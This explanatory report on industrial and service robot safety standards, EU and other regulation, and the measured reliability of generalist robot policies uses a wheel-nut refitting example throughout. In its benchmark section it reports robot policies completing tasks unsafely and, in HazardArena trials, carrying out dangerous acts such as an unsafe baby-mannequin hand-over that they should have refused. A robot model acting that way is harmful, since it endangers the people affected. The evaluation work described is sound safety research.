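ISO 10218, the standard for industrial robots, has two parts, both revised in February 2025. Part 1 covers the robot itself, which it treats as an incomplete machine because an arm without a tool or a task cannot yet do anything. Part 2 covers the application, meaning the arm with its tool, its workpiece and the space around it. An assessor therefore has to assess the whole wheel-fitting bay, and a garage that puts a welding torch on the same arm needs a new assessment.

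In IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots*, Matthias Umbreit, a member of the ISO robotics committee, describes the changes. The old edition called for PL d for every function. The new Part 2 gives each function a default level, which a designer may change after a more thorough risk assessment. The default is PL c for an emergency stop, and PL d for both a protective stop, which a device such as a scanner triggers, and the function that holds the robot to a reduced speed of at most 250 millimetres per second. Part 2 also limits the force and pressure of contact between robot and person, and treats clamping a person's hand separately from only pushing their arm.

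Another addition is a safe "normal stop", for example at the end of a shift, in which the robot must not accidentally let go of its load. This is related to the problem of half-finished work but doesn't cover it, because a robot could stop with its wrench held securely and a nut still loose.

ISO's *Robotics* (2025), Part 1 of ISO 10218, excludes consumer products and service robots in places open to the public. Those fall under ISO 13482, whose current edition dates from 2014 and covers personal care robots. The final draft of its second edition, ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*, extends to professional and commercial uses and includes conditions for physical contact with people. Le Fil Robotique's *Robots humanoïdes* (2026), summarising a guide for Robot Magazine, reported on 21 September 2026 that the new edition was in final approval but unpublished.

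Cutting the power is the usual way to make a machine safe, but a two-legged robot without power falls over and may fall onto the person who pressed the stop button. ISO 25785-1 will cover industrial mobile robots that need active control to stay upright, however many legs they have. Carole Franklin, who directs standards development at the Association for Advancing Automation, told ZDNet Korea that more than 120 experts from 17 countries are working on it and aim to publish around May 2028, a schedule she called fast for a standard. Her committee is trying to avoid overlaps with ISO 13482 and with the standard for driverless industrial trucks.

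For a single model of robot that a company sells to both households and garages, the position in October 2026 is roughly this:

| Where the robot works | Most likely standard |
|---|---|
| A home, on a stable wheeled base | ISO 13482:2014 |
| A closed workshop, as a fixed arm | ISO 10218-1 for the arm, ISO 10218-2 for the bay |
| A workshop that customers walk through | ISO 13482, because the public has access |
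| A closed workshop, on two legs | None yet for the risk of falling; ISO 25785-1 once it appears |

The boundaries between the table's rows are less clear in practice. A small garage may not count as an industrial environment, and one that has customers inside on Saturdays could move between rows within a week. Le Fil Robotique sensibly concludes that a buyer should define where the robot will work, what it will do and who will be around it before talking to a manufacturer. This advice is hard to apply to a generalist robot, which is marketed as not requiring the buyer to make those decisions.

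### The EU Machinery Regulation

From 20 January 2027, machines on the European market must comply with the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), which replaces the Machinery Directive of 2006. IBF Solutions lists the corrections that moved the date from 14 January, which many guides still give. The Commission listed the 2025 edition of ISO 10218 in the Official Journal under the old Directive on 7 September 2026, about four months before the Regulation replaces it. Anyone who plans to sell a robot in 2027 therefore has to check whether the Commission has also listed the standard under the Regulation.

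For most machinery, manufacturers assess compliance themselves. The European Parliament's summary lists six categories that a third party must assess. Two concern machine learning: safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that ensure safety functions, and machinery with such systems built in. Another is vehicle servicing lifts. In a robotic garage, a third party would have to assess the lift, but the manufacturer could assess the robot that fits the wheels if its safety functions used no machine learning of this kind.

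The scope of the machine-learning categories depends on what "self-evolving" means. Article 3 of the Regulation defines 38 terms, but not this one. Cristal Standards (2025), a consultancy, asks whether the term covers only systems that keep learning after sale or also those that were trained beforehand and then stayed fixed. Most machine learning used in machines is the fixed kind. On the narrower reading, a learned person detector with frozen parameters could control the protective stop without any outside assessment. That would be a poor result, because a frozen detector can misjudge a crouching mechanic just as badly as one that keeps learning.

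The wheel-tightening policy probably isn't covered on either reading. The European Union defines a safety function as one that serves a protective measure meant to eliminate or reduce a risk, and whose failure could increase that risk. Tightening nuts is the robot's ordinary task and isn't meant to protect people from the robot.

The rule on modifications has a similar gap. A "substantial modification", which can be digital, must be one the manufacturer did not foresee. It must also create a new hazard or increase a risk in a way that calls for new guards, protective devices, or measures to keep the machine stable and strong. The software update in the earlier example, which made a fleet leave one wheel in a hundred loose, would not qualify, because the manufacturer planned it and no guard or stronger base would fix the problem.

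A home robot may not fall under the Regulation, which excludes household appliances for domestic use if EU rules on low-voltage or radio equipment cover them. Those rules would cover nearly any robot with a plug or Wi-Fi. It is debatable whether a machine that folds laundry and empties the dishwasher is a household appliance. If it is, moving the same robot from the kitchen to the garage would change which law applies to it, as well as which standard.

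### The AI Act after July 2026

The AI Act places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, postponed those duties to 2 December 2027 for listed uses, such as certain systems in critical infrastructure, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

The Omnibus also moved machinery into the group of products for which sector law takes the lead, so most of the Act no longer applies to machines directly. Instead, the Commission must add AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. These must reflect the Act's rules on matters such as data quality, human oversight, accuracy, quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and the reporting of serious incidents. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* takes this to mean that a manufacturer will in principle not need a separate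 assessment under the AI Act. The Machinery Regulation will apply without these additions for about eighteen months.

The additions cover a wheel-tightening policy only if it meets the Act's two tests for AI in products. The policy must be a safety component or itself the regulated product, and the law for that product must require a third-party assessment. Coverage would help, since a manufacturer would find out about lost wheels through monitoring after sale.

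The new text is ambiguous about what counts as a safety component. It excludes AI used solely for non-safety aspects of automation or quality control, but includes any AI whose failure "would endanger health and safety". Read literally, this includes a policy that decides when a wheel nut is tight. The recitals, which explain the law's purpose, support a narrower reading. They tie a safety function to the provider's intended purpose and state that operating inside a regulated product is not enough on its own.

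Even if the literal reading is correct, the policy must also meet the second test to count as high-risk. That test depends on the Machinery Regulation, which requires outside assessment only when machine learning ensures a safety function in the Regulation's own, narrower sense. Because the robot's failures endanger drivers rather than mechanics, it can stay outside the high-risk rules. A court or a Commission guideline could settle this differently, but this is the more natural reading of the current texts.

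For inspection, the Act's separate list of uses might matter more. It includes safety components in the management and operation of road traffic, and a robot that reports on the condition of a road bridge could arguably count as such a component. If so, the Act's duties would begin in December 2027.

The Omnibus also gives developers a legal way to gather evidence before sale. Member states may allow tests of high-risk AI in machinery under real conditions, following a plan the developer agrees with the authority. A government could use this to allow robots in a few garages, with a mechanic checking every wheel.

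### The United States and China

The United States has no counterpart to the Machinery Regulation. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration has no standard specific to robots. It relies on general rules, such as those on machine guarding, and on employers' duty under the Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 to keep workplaces free of recognised hazards likely to cause death or serious physical harm to employees. That duty does not cover the drivers who later use the repaired cars, because they are not employees of the garage. For household robots, the Consumer Product Safety Commission can order recalls and manufacturers must report serious defects, but the Commission does not approve robots before sale.

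Some of the current standards are voluntary, including ANSI/A3 R15.06 (the American version of ISO 10218) and UL 4600, which covers safety cases for autonomous products. Peggy Johnson, chief executive of the humanoid maker Agility Robotics, has asked policymakers to favour voluntary, industry-led standards over binding regulation. Le Fil Robotique points out that such recommendations also serve Agility's commercial interests.

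China is planning standards for the field as a single system. It issued a standards system for humanoid robots earlier in 2026, and the industry ministry followed in August with a draft guideline. According to Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026), the draft calls for at least 100 key standards by 2028 and for more than 200 companies to apply them. The comment period ran from 25 August to 23 September.

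Some items in the draft come closer to addressing the quality of a robot's work than anything in the European texts. The draft proposes methods for testing and grading what a humanoid robot can do, and requirements for operational capability in industrial settings. It would also give each robot a unique identifier, which could help a garage trace the cars that a faulty robot had serviced. But these are only plans for standards. A "capability" grade could mean that a robot fitted one wheel correctly in front of an examiner or that it fitted ten thousand in a row correctly, and the draft's value for assurance will depend on which meaning the committees choose.

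### What the Mantis certificate covers

Mantis Robotics' *MR-1 Robot Arm Now Certified to ISO 10218 and ISO 13849* (2026) announced on 24 February that SGS Fimko, a Finnish testing and certification company, had certified the arm to ISO 10218-1 and ISO 13849-1. The arm reaches 900 millimetres, carries 5 kilograms and moves at up to 10 metres per second, forty times the reduced speed in ISO 10218-2. It works without a fence, using built-in sensors to detect objects within range and changing its speed and behaviour as people approach.

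Mantis says that the arm has 47 safety functions, compared with 17 in the most widely used robots, and that all 47 reach PL d. This rating means that the hardware behind each function should fail dangerously less than once in a million hours. That is a substantial achievement if the sensing works as described. The higher count is less informative, because it doesn't measure how much risk each function removes.

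The certificate names Part 1 of ISO 10218, so it covers the arm as an incomplete machine. A garage that bolts the arm to the floor and gives it a wrench still needs an assessment of the whole application under Part 2. The arm also carries the CE mark, which is the manufacturer's own statement that the product meets European law. Mantis credits "Physical AI" for the arm's performance but does not say whether machine learning contributes to the certified functions. From January 2027, whether a new model with the same design needs a third-party assessment in Europe could depend on that.

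Suppose a garage lets a VLA control this arm. The arm has a 5-kilogram limit, so it could hold a wrench but not lift a wheel. If the VLA tightens one nut to only half the required torque, the certificate is still accurate. All 47 safety functions have worked, and nobody in the bay has been hurt.

A safety function can even contribute to the defect. If a mechanic walks past while the robot is tightening the fourth nut, the arm stops, as it should. But if the robot then resumes at the fifth nut, the driver leaves with the fourth one loose. To prevent this, the garage needs a record of which nuts are finished, and neither standard in the certificate requires one.

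### The people who rely on the work

These rules mostly protect people near the machine. The Machinery Regulation is meant to protect "persons" in general, but its detailed requirements focus on the danger zone, the area in and around a machine where someone is at risk. Research has a similar emphasis. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies and found that most concentrate on physical safety.

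Machinery law covers the safety of the tool, while other rules, such as those on vehicle repair and inspector qualifications, govern the work. This division is defensible when a human mechanic uses a certified power wrench, because the mechanic decides when a nut is tight. A learned robot may make that decision itself, but the rules governing the work mostly assume that a trained person does.

Machinery law can protect people who are nowhere near the machine. It already requires makers of food machinery to avoid any risk of infection or sickness, which protects the customers who eat the food. A legislator could write a similar requirement for machines that repair brakes and wheels.

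The Commission could sooner use a smaller power, which is to add a category of machinery to the third-party list if the risk is serious and existing methods of risk assessment are uncertain for a new technology. Learned repair robots would be a plausible candidate. The Commission must weigh the number of people at risk, whether the harm is reversible, and accident data from at least the previous four years, which no new kind of robot has. Listing the robots would bring in an outside assessor but would not give that assessor any requirement about the nuts.

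## How reliable are generalist robots now?

The best generalist policies succeed in more than 90% of attempts at chores that resemble their training. The rate drops to about 50–80% in unfamiliar homes, or on tasks for which the model has no training examples from that robot. Many of these figures come from the companies that make the models, and most measure whether the robot finished the task, which doesn't show whether it did so safely.

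### Results on real robots

Ai and colleagues report that π0.7 often succeeds more than 90% of the time on tasks in its training data and 60–80% of the time on new tasks or new pairings of task and robot. It folded T-shirts with an 80% success rate on a heavy two-armed industrial robot, although its developer had collected no laundry data on that robot. Ten experienced teleoperators, who steer a robot's arms remotely, each made three attempts on the same robot without practice and succeeded 80.6% of the time. (No whole number of successes in 30 attempts gives 80.6%, so either the count or the rate is wrong.) Success required three folds, each within 5 inches (13 cm) of the intended line, and the top grade for the finished shape. Matching these operators is a real achievement, but they were working through an awkward machine and would presumably have folded nearly every shirt by hand.

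Figure, a maker of humanoid robots, tested its Helix 2.5 model in 30 homes that were new to it. The tasks were tidying living rooms, folding towels and making beds, and a trial counted as a success only if the robot finished the whole task. By the company's own figures, the robots completed 56% of trials (Salvador, 2026, *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*), while a version trained without Figure's recordings of human behaviour completed 9%.

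*FluxVLA Engine* (2026), an academic comparison, reports raw success counts for seven policy configurations on six real-robot tasks. Physical Intelligence's older π0.5 succeeded most often, in 65 of 90 trials, ahead of Nvidia's GR00T N1.7 with 56 and FastWAM with 55. π0.5 also led on a second set of four tasks, with 77.5%, but GR00T N1.7 led on another set, with 88%. The six-task comparison gave each configuration an average of 15 trials per task, far too few to reveal rare errors.

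Comparing success rates between papers is harder still. Abuelsamen's *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) surveyed 113 papers on robots with multi-fingered hands. Only 70 gave the number of trials, and although 98 gave a success criterion, no two criteria were the same. One paper requires the robot to hold an object 10 cm above the table for 20 seconds, while another accepts half a second in simulation. In one project, the policy's own output signals when the goal has been reached, so the result of a trial depends partly on the policy being tested.

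### Deployments and the people who step in

At BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina, a humanoid robot made by Figure takes a car part from a plastic box, puts it on a cart and pulls the cart away. Ulrich Wieland, the BMW vice president in charge of the plant's logistics, told reporters in June that humanoids were still slower than people but advancing quickly, according to Vanguardia's *Robots humanoides*. The robot doesn't fasten the parts. If it puts one in the wrong place, a worker will probably notice when reaching for it.

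There are more figures for warehouse and laundry work. In February, Physical Intelligence (2026) presented accounts by two robot companies that use π0.6, the predecessor of π0.7. Ultra, which packs online orders, reported running a full shift at "96.4% autonomy". Weave folds laundry in a San Francisco laundromat and measures autonomy as a percentage of total time. If Ultra measures it the same way, a person had to help for about 17 minutes of an eight-hour shift.

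Autonomy in this sense doesn't measure how often a robot succeeds, since a robot could work alone for an hour and pack ten orders wrongly. Ultra's remote staff step in when the model has trouble, so the correct orders customers receive depend on both the model and the staff. Weave's remote specialists likewise step in until a fold is presentable.

This works for parcels and shirts because a camera shows the dropped item or the crooked sleeve, but a camera would not show an under-tightened wheel nut. A garage that copied the arrangement could help a robot that had dropped its wrench and still return a car with a loose wheel.

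### One model, many success rates

π0.5 is a good model for studying how far a success rate carries over to other tasks, because several groups have tested it. In *Addressing the Orchestration Gap in Generalist Robots via Physical Agency* (2026), it moved named objects to named places on a real robot in 19 of 20 attempts. It then failed all 20 attempts in which the instruction only described the object. It could put an eggplant on a plate, but when the instruction called for the ratatouille ingredient, it failed five times out of five, although the ingredient was an eggplant. The paper's own system, Pigey, succeeded in all 20, so the problem has a remedy. But nobody could have guessed from the 95% that the problem existed.

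*RoboLab* (Yang, Dagli and colleagues, 2026) introduced 120 simulated pick-and-place tasks and used them to test policies trained only on recordings of real robots. One of these policies, π0.5, completed 28% overall, including 66% on tasks that involve counting but only 10% on tasks that depend on what an object is for. *SafeVLA-Bench* (Fan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested π0.5 on two older simulated test suites, LIBERO for tabletop tasks and RoboCasa-365 for kitchen tasks.

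| Test of π0.5 | Setting | Success | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO tabletop tasks | Simulation | 96.6% | Fan and colleagues |
| Moving objects named in the instruction | Real robot | 95% | *Addressing the Orchestration Gap* |
| Six mixed tasks | Real robot | 72% | *FluxVLA Engine* |
| RoboCasa-365 kitchen tasks | Simulation | 42% | Fan and colleagues |
| 120 pick-and-place tasks | Simulation | 28% | *RoboLab* |
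| Moving objects the instruction only describes | Real robot | 0% | *Addressing the Orchestration Gap* |

Part of the spread arises because the groups did not all run identical copies of the model. Developers usually train a model further on examples of the tasks before testing it. LIBERO often uses nearly the same scenes for training and testing, so a high score partly reflects how closely the test resembles the training. For the same reason, a garage can't assume that a robot will succeed as often on rusty steel wheels as it did on clean alloy ones.

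Customers can also change the model. In October, Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) announced a service that lets robot builders upload their own data and train the company's latest models on it. Each builder ends up with a different policy, so the published rates for the original model don't apply to it.

The wording of an instruction can matter more than the choice of model. According to BusinessGhana, Physical Intelligence researcher Lucy Shi described an early air-fryer experiment in which the success rate rose from 5% to 95% after the team spent about half an hour refining how it explained the task to the model. Exame's *Startup cria robô capaz de realizar tarefas sem programação prévia* (2026) credits human guidance for the same improvement. On either account, a mechanic who types a hurried instruction may get the lower success rate.

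### Finished but unsafe

Fan and colleagues designed SafeVLA-Bench to measure how a robot behaves during a task, which a success rate doesn't capture. The benchmark keeps the tasks and success criteria of LIBERO and RoboCasa-365, records each run, and checks the recording against eight kinds of limit. For example, contact force must stay below 200 newtons (roughly the weight of 20 kilograms), objects that are not part of the task must not move more than 5 millimetres, and a carried object must not tilt more than 15 degrees. The other limits cover slipping grasps, overloaded joints and the arm touching itself. Each limit applies only where it makes sense, so the tilt limit doesn't apply when the task is to put a bottle in a wine rack.

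The researchers write the limits in signal temporal logic, a notation for conditions that must hold over time. For the force limit, the result is a safety margin ρ, computed from the contact force F at each moment t:

$$\rho = \min_t \,(200 - F(t))$$

A run is safe only if no applicable margin is negative. If a robot puts a cup in a cabinet but strikes the door with 260 newtons on the way, the run is successful but unsafe, because the margin is −60.

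Policies often complete tasks unsafely. Fifteen policies succeeded in more than 90% of the tabletop runs, yet 18–28% of their runs were unsafe. In the kitchens, 38–56% of the *successful* runs broke at least one limit, and policies that succeeded more often were no safer. Xiaomi-Robotics-1 succeeded in 81.9% of its kitchen runs and GigaWorld-Policy-0.1 in 43.1%, but they stayed within the limits at similar rates, 50.1% and 52.0%.

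These numbers include minor violations, such as pushing a neighbouring cup 6 millimetres, so they do not show that half of all kitchen runs are dangerous. In one task, moving an object from a drawer to a counter, every successful run of every policy broke a limit, which suggests a problem with the task or the limit. The more durable finding is that training for success does not teach a policy to respect limits that the success criterion ignores. When Fan and colleagues trained π0.5 on pairs of successful runs and marked the safe one as better, its share of safe tabletop runs rose from 85.0% to 90.8%. Success labels alone could not have taught it to prefer the safe run, because both runs in each pair had succeeded.

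HazardArena exposes a different gap, in which the robot may move gently and still do something it should have refused to do. Its paired scenes differ only in the meaning of an object. Chen and colleagues ran the older model π0 on a physical arm, with 100 trials per instruction and an operator beside the emergency stop. After training on safe tasks alone, the robot completed 46.0% of the safe tasks and 39.6% of the dangerous ones. In the hand-over task, where a soft mannequin stood in for a baby, it completed 89% of the safe hand-overs and 82% of the dangerous ones, and an ordinary success rate would count both as successes.

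A low completion rate on dangerous tasks isn't reassuring either, because the robot may simply be too clumsy to finish them. Chen and colleagues therefore record whether the robot comes within 10 centimetres of the relevant object, whether it reaches the critical position just before harm, and whether it completes the act. In the simulated power-socket task, the model NORA finished slightly less often than VLA-Adapter (34% against 36%) but reached the critical position far more often (62% against 46%). With more practice at the movement, NORA would have been the more dangerous of the two.

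Adding examples of refusal to the training cut dangerous completions on the physical arm from 39.6% to 0.4%, and the robot did the safe tasks about as well as before. This large improvement covers only the kinds of hazard that someone thought to include.

### What simulation leaves out

LIBERO and RoboCasa-365 both run on the physics engine MuJoCo, which calculates contact once per time step and so smooths out short, sharp impacts. In the tabletop runs, the typical force violation lasted a single control step. The simulator is therefore least accurate for the events that the force limit is meant to catch. The scenes also contain no people, and SafeVLA-Bench does not score burns or actual spills. In a small check on a physical arm, Fan and colleagues used video to judge two of the eight kinds of limit and found that 4 of 26 successful runs were unsafe.

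Simulated results don't always rank policies correctly. *Ludi0.1* (2026) matched a simulator to a real humanoid robot's timing, cameras, surroundings and motors, but the simulated ranking of policies still sometimes differed from the ranking on the robot. It therefore used simulation only to decide which policies to test on the robot. RoboLab reports more encouraging results, with scores that correlate with those from real-robot benchmarks. These findings are compatible because a simulator can be accurate enough to separate strong models from weak ones but not to choose between two close ones, let alone to predict how often a real robot will leave a nut loose.

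All eight SafeVLA-Bench limits concern events during the run, so they don't check the finished work for latent defects. If a simulated robot tightened a nut to only half the specified torque without bumping into anything, and the success criterion required only that the nut be on the stud, the run would count as both successful and safe.

### The distance to one wheel in 10,000

The illustrative target for the wheel was at most one error in 10,000 refits. π0.5's 95% success rate on simple pick-and-place means one failure in 20, which is 500 times the target and 60 times the more lenient estimate of 1 in 1,200. Figure's 44% failure rate in unfamiliar homes is 4,400 times the target. None of these robots was fitting wheels, so the ratios show only the rough size of the gap.

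A wheel also has several nuts. If it has five and errors on them are independent, each nut can go wrong at most about once in 50,000 times. Small failure rates add up quickly. According to *HolidayFactory 1.0* (Holiday Robotics, 2026), a robot that succeeds at 95% of single jobs completes 20 in a row only 36% of the time, and one that succeeds at 99% does so 82% of the time. A car with five nuts per wheel has 20, so even the second robot would get at least one nut wrong on nearly one car in five.

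Errors on a real wheel would be correlated, because if one stud is rusty, its neighbours probably are too. More cars would then leave with no errors, but the errors that did occur would cluster on the same wheel, where they are most dangerous. Laboratory trials also miss how one failed attempt affects the next, because they usually start from a freshly arranged scene. In a workshop, a cross-threaded nut is still there when the robot tries again.

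Reliability is improving quickly. *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026), by Playground, a company that sells robot evaluations, tracks the share of tasks that the best policy completes at least 80% of the time. On five benchmarks, that share rose from 17% to 25% over a year, then to 43% in the three months to late November. Playground attributes the faster rise to two general-purpose language models, GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2. Language models now rank above every dedicated robot model in its index. Results on precision tasks, the closest in the index to fitting nuts, showed no measurable progress for a year and then improved sharply.

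If the pace holds, Playground projects that the top system will finish nine in ten of the hardest tasks on a leading real-robot benchmark within a year. The failure rate would still be far above the wheel limit. A trend in tasks that pass 80% success is also a poor guide to how long it takes to get from 99% to 99.99%, because failures become rarer and developers have fewer examples to learn from.

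### Counting failures by severity

Failures in these trials include many that would be harmless in a garage, such as a robot that gives up. Comparing a total failure rate with the wheel target is therefore unfair to a robot that fails visibly and too kind to one that fails silently. Suppose two robots each refit 100,000 wheels:

| Outcome | Robot A | Robot B |
|---|---|---|
| Wheel correctly fitted | 95,000 | 99,000 |
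| Robot stops and calls a mechanic | 4,980 | 890 |
| Robot finishes with a fault, and a mechanic finds it | 19 | 10 |
| Car leaves with a fault nobody has noticed | 1 | 100 |

The illustrative tolerance allowed ten unnoticed bad wheels per million. Robot A just meets that limit, while Robot B leaves 100 times as many as it allows. Any comparison based on success rates would still rank Robot B higher, because it fails only a fifth as often as Robot A.

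The last row should be divided further by severity, because one slightly under-tightened nut is much less dangerous than five loose ones. SafeVLA-Bench does this by scoring each violation from 0, at the limit, to 1, at a level fixed in advance as severe. With a limit of 200 newtons and a severe level of 400, a contact of 201 newtons scores 0.005, one of 300 scores 0.5, and one of 500 scores 1. Each run gets the score of its worst violation, and the Violation Severity Index is the average over all runs. Among the nine kitchen policies, π0 had the fewest unsafe successes, 12.3% of its runs, but the worst index, 0.318. Its violations went far past the limits, and many occurred in failed runs, which don't count as unsafe successes.

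An average can still hide the cases that matter most, because one run in a hundred with a score of 1 gives the same index as ten with a score of 0.1. A garage should therefore ask for the number of wheels at each grade of fault. To count these, someone has to measure every nut after every test refit, including on the wheels the robot reported as finished.

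## How much testing would show that a robot is reliable enough?

A garage that measures every nut after every test refit still has to decide how many refits to test. To rule out an error rate of 1 in 10,000, the limit from the illustrative harm estimate, it needs about 30,000 refits without an error. Researchers have published several ways to evaluate robots with fewer trials. These methods help developers, who mostly compare policies that fail often, but they are much less useful for showing that errors are this rare.

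### The failure-free count

If a robot gets each wheel wrong with probability p, its chance of fitting n wheels in a row correctly is (1 − p)^n. A robot that gets one wheel in ten wrong will still fit ten in a row correctly about 35% of the time, so ten correct wheels are weak evidence of reliability. The same robot will fit 29 in a row correctly less than 5% of the time.

A 95% confidence bound rests on this reasoning. The tester picks the error rate to rule out, then runs enough trials that a robot with that rate would pass at most 5% of the time:

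$$(1-p)^n \le 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad n \ge \frac{\ln(0.05)}{\ln(1-p)}$$

For small p, n is close to 3/p. The last column of the table assumes that one robot works around the clock and that each trial takes ten minutes, including the time to measure the nuts.

| Error rate to rule out | Trials with no error | Trials with one error | Trials with two errors | Time for the error-free run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
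| 1 in 10 | 29 | 46 | 61 | 5 hours |
| 1 in 1,200 | 3,594 | about 5,700 | about 7,600 | 25 days |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | about 47,400 | about 63,000 | 208 days |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | about 3 million | about 4.7 million | about 6.3 million | 57 years |

A common test for inspectors also uses 29 flaws, the same number as in the first row. The second row is the more lenient wheel limit that the Japanese accident counts suggested, and testing to it would take less than a month. Running identical copies of the model on 100 robots would cut the 208 days to about two and the 57 years to about seven months.

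For runs with errors, the calculation adds up the chances of every result at least as good as the observed one. With k errors in n trials, the condition, which Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026) use in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, is

$$\sum_{j=0}^{k}\binom{n}{j}p^j(1-p)^{n-j} \le 0.05$$

A single error therefore raises the number of refits needed to show an error rate below 1 in 10,000 by more than half. The tester also has to set the permitted number of errors in advance. Someone who plans an error-free run, sees one error and then carries on to 47,400 refits gives the robot two chances to pass. A robot with an error rate of exactly 1 in 10,000 would then pass about 7.6% of the time instead of 5%.

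Robots that are reliable enough can also fail this test. A robot that errs once in 20,000 refits is twice as good as required, but it has only a 22% chance of completing 29,956 refits without an error. A robot ten times as good as required has a 74% chance. A manufacturer therefore needs either a robot far better than the limit or a longer test that permits a few errors.

Published trial counts are far smaller. Most robotics studies base their success rates on about 20 to 40 trials, according to *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2025). When π0.5 moved named objects correctly in 19 of 20 attempts, the result ruled out only failure rates above about 22%. Succeeding in all 20 would have ruled out rates above 14%.

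### What the count assumes

The formula assumes that trials are independent, like rolls of a die. If a tester saves effort by refitting all four wheels of each car, 29,956 refits involve only 7,489 cars, and the wheels on one car share their age, rust and thread type. In the extreme case where all four refits on a car always succeed or fail together, the test contains only 7,489 independent trials and rules out only failure rates of 1 in 2,500 or higher. Refitting the same wheel 30,000 times on a test rig reveals little about any other wheel. A policy such as π0.7 adds some variation by starting each movement from random noise, but this doesn't vary physical conditions such as rust on the studs.

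The test conditions must also match real use. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) requires test cases that statistically represent the inputs in operation. It adds that nobody at the time knew how to predict a program's reliability in one environment from tests in another. A garage whose robot takes instructions from a fixed menu could draw its test cars at random from last year's jobs. Representative testing is harder for a generalist robot because its users write the tasks, so no record of their requests exists before the sale.

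Even then, an error-free run limits only the average error rate across all those jobs. A car model that accounts for one job in a thousand would appear in about 30 of the 29,956 refits, enough to show only that the robot gets fewer than about one in ten of those cars wrong. The garage would need about 360,000 refits, or almost seven years of work for one robot, to establish a limit of 1 in 10,000 separately for each of a dozen car models.

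The formula also assumes the model stays the same. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a repair to a program can introduce a new fault, and that there is no upper limit on how much harm a bad repair can do. Engineers can at least see which lines of a conventional program changed. Retraining a VLA can change billions of parameters at once, so strictly speaking the count starts again from zero. If the developer releases an update every month, the garage needs seven test robots working day and night to finish one test before the next update.

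Finally, the tester has to recognise every error. If the torque check misses half of the badly fitted wheels, a run of 29,956 refits with no recorded error rules out only error rates of 1 in 5,000 or higher.

### The classic argument that testing cannot reach very low rates

Two papers argued in 1993 that nobody could demonstrate the reliability then required of the most critical software. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli of NASA considered a system whose probability of failing during a ten-hour flight must be at most one in a billion. Its average time to failure would be about 10 billion hours, so testers running 10,000 copies at once would wait 114 years on average for the first failure.

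Fixing faults during testing and extrapolating the improvement does not shorten the testing enough. Butler and Finelli used data from an experiment in which one program's probability of failure per input fell from 98% after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the programmers would have to remove 23 faults to reach the target, and finding the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years.

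Littlewood and Strigini explain that progress slows because the faults that cause frequent failures appear early, and programmers remove them first. The remaining faults appear less and less often, so each repair improves the program less. In one command and control system, the total test time grew almost twelvefold between the 40th and the 130th failure, but the average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of running. A robot's developers could expect the same pattern. They would soon discover that it struggles with rusty threads, but they might wait years to see a car whose previous owner had mixed two kinds of wheel nut.

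A popular remedy is to have separate teams build several versions and decide between their outputs by vote. Two versions that each fail once in 1,000 times would fail together once in a million times only if their failures were independent. Butler and Finelli argue that experiments cannot establish independence at such low rates, because testers would have to observe the joint failures. The problem is likely to be worse for VLAs, since many are first trained on similar web data and may misread the same unusual scene.

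### Replies to the argument

The argument applies to much lower failure rates than the wheel limit. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, recall that a requirement of less than one failure in a billion hours prompted their paper. At ten wheels an hour, the wheel limit of 1 error in 10,000 is one error per 1,000 hours. Butler and Finelli would place that on the border between "low" and "moderate" reliability, and they reserve "ultrareliability" for rates below one failure in 10 million hours. To qualify, a wheel robot would have to err less than once in 100 million refits, and one robot would need about 5,700 years to demonstrate it. Testing for the limit of 1 in 10,000 is expensive but possible.

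A moderately reliable robot can also be good enough if people fail so often at the same task that the robot would lower the risk. Littlewood and Strigini mention robotic surgery as an example. The same may be true of refitting wheels beside a snowy motorway.

Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, replies that engineers can measure software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all. He worries that standards therefore won't require the measurement, and that companies which merely follow a standard will miss opportunities to reduce risk. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508, the general standard for safety-related electronics, highly recommends statistical testing at its most demanding level but acknowledges that ultra-high reliability is hard to demonstrate that way.

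Another approach is to add a second device so simple that engineers can argue it has no design faults. Suppose about 3,000 trials show that the policy leaves a nut loose in at most 1 in 1,000 refits, and engineers put the chance of any design fault in a torque-limiting wrench at 1 in 100. Leaving wear aside, the chance that both let a loose nut through is then at most 1 in 100,000. However, the 1 in 100 figure is a judgement rather than a test result, and it doesn't cover somebody setting the wrench to the wrong torque for the car.

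Supervised work can also count as testing. A fleet that refits a million wheels a year completes 29,956 refits in eleven days. If a mechanic measures every nut before the car leaves, the fleet can gather evidence on real cars while customers are protected. This is probably the most practical way to reach the wheel limit, as long as the model stays frozen and the owner will pay for both a robot and a mechanic.

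### Comparing two policies takes fewer trials

Developers usually want to know whether a new version is better than the old one. They can often find out with a few dozen trials, particularly if they can stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough. Stopping an ordinary test at a favourable moment makes a false conclusion more likely, but a sequential test keeps the chance of one below a set level however often the tester looks at the results.

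Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, introduce a sequential test called N-SCORE. It works like a gambler who bets that the new policy is better:

1. The tester starts with evidence X = 1 and runs one trial of each policy.
2. Each trial gets a score from 0 to 1. The score is r₁ for the new policy and r₀ for the old one.
3. The tester multiplies X by 1 + ξ(r₁ − r₀), where ξ is the size of the bet. It lies between 0 and 1, and the tester may set it using earlier trials only.
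4. When X reaches 20, the tester stops and concludes that the new policy is better.

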